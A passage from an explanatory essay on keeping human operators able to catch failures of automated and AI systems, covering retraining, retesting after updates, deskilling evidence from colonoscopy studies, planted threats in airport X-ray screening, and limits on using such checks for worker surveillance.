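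Developers can lengthen the time budget by lowering a car's top speed or making it brake earlier, as in the braking example. An office agent could hold each outgoing email for ten minutes so the user can cancel it. But extra time helps only if people use it, and many of the Volvo drivers who crashed had watched the obstacle approach while they waited for the car to act.

Recommendation 9 would require any AI that could do harm to revert to a safe state when it doesn't perform properly. Level 3 cars already have to stop themselves if the driver doesn't respond. Other systems have no obvious safe state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and an infusion pump that switches itself off may deprive a patient of a drug. A system also can't revert in response to a failure it hasn't detected. HFES partly addresses this by asking that AI operate in a less risky way when it is uncertain. For instance,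 a car could slow down in heavy rain before its cameras have missed anything.

If operators cope in some conditions but not in others, the developer can restrict the product to the conditions in which they cope, provided that the product enforces the limit. For example, a scan-reading tool could reject images from types of scanner that weren't in the test. The restricted version still needs its own demonstration, rather than the old results with the bad conditions removed, because participants may just have been lucky in the conditions that remain.

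### Returning the task to the operator

Another option is to give people breaks from monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency study, with an automated routine that monitored the engines. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for 10 minutes. In a second group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took it over. The control groups left the task to the automation throughout.

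All the groups were poor at detecting failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. The two groups given 10 minutes of manual control detected significantly more failures afterward. The second group's result suggests that a product could return manual control only to people who need it, but it would first have to measure how well each person was monitoring.

The benefit lasted into the rest of a 90-minute experiment, which is little evidence about months of use. A developer might also try shorter periods of manual control. *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, a later thesis, examines 5-minute periods separated by about 20 minutes of automation. On that schedule, the operator would spend a fifth of the time in manual control, a serious drawback in a product that people buy to save effort. Each return to manual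 control is also a takeover, so the system has to time it for a quiet moment.

### Why training is the weakest remedy

In Recommendation 10, HFES wants developers to train operators in what a system can do, what it can't do and how it behaves. HFES also expects evidence that the training works on beginners. But training operators in response to a failed demonstration leaves the design unchanged and relies on every user attending the training and remembering it. Someone who borrows a car or buys one second-hand may get no training. A written warning is even weaker, because many people won't read it.

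Operators also often fail when they have the knowledge they need. Many of the Volvo drivers crashed into the kind of obstacle that their training had covered. The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners.

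Experiencing failures seems to work better than being told about them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that the aid missed, and the others were only told that it might fail. The first group became less complacent about the alarms and overlooked fewer faults that the aid had missed, but they were no less complacent about its diagnoses and no less likely to act on a wrong one.

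The training therefore helped with silent failures but not with confident errors, although a study of 24 people could easily miss a modest effect. A developer who adopts this kind of training should let people experience each kind of failure. The retest should come after a gap long enough for participants to forget some of what they learned, and it should use failures they haven't practised.

### When to refuse approval

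If operators still can't detect failures and take over in time after these changes, the regulator should refuse approval for any use that depends on their doing so. The developer may be able to sell the technology in another form. For example, if drivers can't supervise a car's automated steering, the car could keep its emergency braking and leave the steering to the driver, who would then have a reason to watch the road.

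Retests need new participants, and the regulator should require a substantial change to the product before each one. Otherwise a developer could repeat the test until a weak system passed by luck.

### Why a pass expires

A developer can change a system after it passes, and HFES warns that software updates can dramatically affect how an AI performs. In Recommendation 10, it therefore calls for new training "each time the AI software is updated". Taken literally, this would include every minor bug fix, and people would soon click through the lessons without paying attention. In the explanation before the recommendation, HFES more sensibly calls for further training after updates that affect the AI's behaviour and control.

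An update that makes failures rarer can still increase the number that go unhandled if drivers grow complacent. The car in the earlier example failed once every 1,000 hours and its drivers missed 4% of failures, which left 4 unhandled failures per 100,000 hours. If an update halves the failure rate but drivers then miss 10% of failures, the car will have 5 unhandled failures per 100,000 hours.

Operators' skills can also fade. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker. In the simulation, staff with the weakest checker detected 86.8% of errors while it worked and 75.0% when they first lost it. With the best checker, detection fell from 99.3% to 21.5%. The organisation had stopped paying for practice because a good checker made human skill less valuable from day to day. These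 figures depend on chosen assumptions, so they illustrate how skill could disappear but don't measure how often it does.

Some regulators already require operators to practice regularly, but most people who supervise AI have no equivalent requirement. Gan and Gan describe US rules under which a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, and every licensed operator takes an operating test each year. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

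### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 to help spot growths, and then had it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre, while doctors were getting used to the tool.

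They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

| | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points without AI has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience, so it seems unlikely that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on the tool made doctors less motivated and focused when they worked without it.

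The comparison can't prove that AI caused the fall, because no centre carried on without the tool. The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, and doctors find adenomas much more often in older people. Adjusting for age group, sex and symptoms left the result almost unchanged, but may not have removed every difference. The centres also did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed up appointments. Doctors may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, and these include the more dangerous growths.

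A longer study found no such decline. According to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients at the start got better at working without AI. The others neither improved significantly nor got worse. The team included developers of the AI system, and results from one centre may not apply elsewhere. The two studies suggest that the loss of skill is possible but not inevitable, so a developer should measure it.

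The Polish figures also show how HFES's comparison with manual operation can mislead. A tester who arrived after the AI did would have found that doctors did better with it (25.3%) than without it (22.4%), but the same doctors had managed 28.4% before they had the tool. The manual group should therefore consist of people who haven't been relying on the system, or the tester should measure manual performance before the system arrives. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% wasn't statistically significant after adjustment, so the study doesn't establish that AI made the service worse.

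### False threats in airport luggage

Airport security officers who examine X-ray images of luggage hardly ever see a real bomb, so an airport can't judge them by the bombs they find. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a method that many airports use to measure detection during ordinary work. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The officer decides whether the bag contains a threat and then receives feedback on the planted one. The software records each officer's hit rate, the share of planted threats that the officer catches.

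Many countries require the method. EU rules require officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate to have remedial training and pass a test on X-ray images before they return to screening. In Britain, the Department for Transport lists the approved image library for screening equipment.

Planting threats also makes officers better at catching them. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that officers detect fewer threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to judge that an image shows one. The earlier formula for an ideal operator's criterion can illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose an officer has a d′ of 2.93, and missing a threat is 100 times as bad as searching a harmless bag. If one bag in 10,000 contains a threat, the officer would catch 46% of threats. If planted images raise the share to one bag in 50, and the officer takes them as seriously as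 real threats, the officer would catch 96%, but would also search 11% of harmless bags, up from about 0.1%. That many unnecessary searches may be acceptable when looking for bombs, but not when looking for minor mistakes by an office agent.

The hit rate is a fair measure only if planted threats look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 planted images from one airport, and the officers judged that 34% had a visible flaw, showed an unrealistic scene, or both. In earlier interviews, officers' most common example of an unrealistic scene was a threat placed where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The average hit rate at this airport was 88%. If officers had caught all of the flawed or unrealistic images, they would have caught only 82% of the others. Officers might also learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons.

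### Planting errors in other AI systems

Airports can plant threats safely because neither answer does harm. An officer who catches a planted gun loses a few seconds, and one who misses it lets through an ordinary bag. Many AI systems don't meet this condition:

| System | Planted error | Safe during real work? |
|---|---|---|
| Office agent | A request to do something harmful, which the software blocks whatever the user answers | Yes |
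| Hiring tool | A misleading assessment of an invented applicant | Yes, if the software removes the applicant before anyone makes a shortlist |
| Scan-reading tool | An old scan with a known diagnosis and a wrong AI reading | Yes, if it delays no real patient and stays out of medical records |
| Power plant | A false reading on a control panel | No, because the correct response could disrupt the real plant |
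| Level 2 car | The car doesn't brake for an obstacle | No |

For plants and cars, testers have to keep using simulators and test tracks. Planted failures could also lead control room operators to assume that a strange reading is probably a drill. Airports limit this problem by waiting until the officer has decided before revealing which threats were planted.

A tester also has to protect the real work. If planted scans add 5% to a radiologist's workload, the hospital must allow time for them. The tester should give feedback immediately after each decision, so that nobody later acts on a planted error. Planting errors can itself make people more alert, so the measured hit rate applies only while planting continues.

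### When to test again

A yearly test would be simple to enforce but too slow for software that changes every week. A developer should have to run a new demonstration when any of these things happens:

1. An update changes which failures occur, how often they occur, or what the operator notices when they do. Replacing the underlying AI model should count unless the developer can show otherwise.
2. The developer changes the alerts, the controls or the operator's task.
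3. People start using the system outside the tested conditions, for example in longer shifts or with less training.
4. An operator misses a failure and serious harm follows, or a kind of failure appears that the demonstration didn't cover.
5. The hit rate for planted errors falls clearly below the pass mark.
6. A fixed period passes, perhaps a year at first, without any of the above. The new participants should be people who have used the system for most of that time.

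For small updates, the developer can first replay the situations from the last demonstration through the new software. If the system fails in the same places, as often as before and with the same visible signs, there is little reason to recruit people for another test. An update that makes failures rarer should still prompt a check some months later, once users have had time to grow complacent.

Where professional operators could lose their skill at working without the AI, the regular test should include a session with it switched off. Gan and Gan also recommend testing the automated checker alone on the same cases, since a fall in its accuracy may reveal a failure that nobody has noticed.

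### What to report from service

As part of Recommendation 6, HFES wants developers to share accident and incident data with government agencies. Accident counts alone don't measure how reliably operators take over, because nobody knows how many failures the operators handled safely. The reporting rules for cars illustrate this problem.

A developer could estimate that number by having independent reviewers judge which of a random sample of interventions prevented harm. It should also search for failures that nobody caught at the time, for instance by comparing a hospital's AI readings with later diagnoses. Each report should give the hours of use, the software version, how many failures the system alerted the operator to and how long the operator had been supervising. Organisations that plant errors should also report the share that operators caught and the number of needless interventions.

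Developers also need to record operators' practice. Gan and Gan write that the FAA encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency would have difficulty determining how often pilots did so.

### Keeping checks from becoming surveillance

Recording every missed error could easily become a way to watch and punish workers. Rapiscan Systems, which makes airport scanners, offers software that compares individual officers by their hits, misses and number of bags. An employer could use similar figures to dismiss people for failures that the system's design made likely.

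Such figures are also unreliable for individuals when there are few planted errors. Suppose 60 employees each receive four planted errors a month and have a 90% chance of catching each one. In an average month, about three employees will miss at least half of theirs by chance. The combined result, based on 240 planted errors, is far more stable, and a fall from 90% to 80% would be noticeable within a month. The combined result is also the right one for deciding whether the system needs another demonstration.

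Employers should therefore report only group results by default, tell staff that planting happens, and give each person their own results privately. They should agree with staff in advance on how long to keep the records and rule out using them for discipline. Workers may still reasonably object to being tested without knowing when. An employer can instead run occasional paid sessions with volunteers, although people who know they are being tested will probably do better than on an ordinary day.

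Individual scores are easier to justify in airport screening, because one officer's poor detection can endanger a whole aircraft, provided that each officer sees enough planted threats for the score to be reliable. The EU responds to a low score with training and then a separate test, which is much fairer than dismissal. For private users such as drivers, the developer can calculate results inside the product and send the regulator only totals, since the regulator doesn't need to know who was driving.
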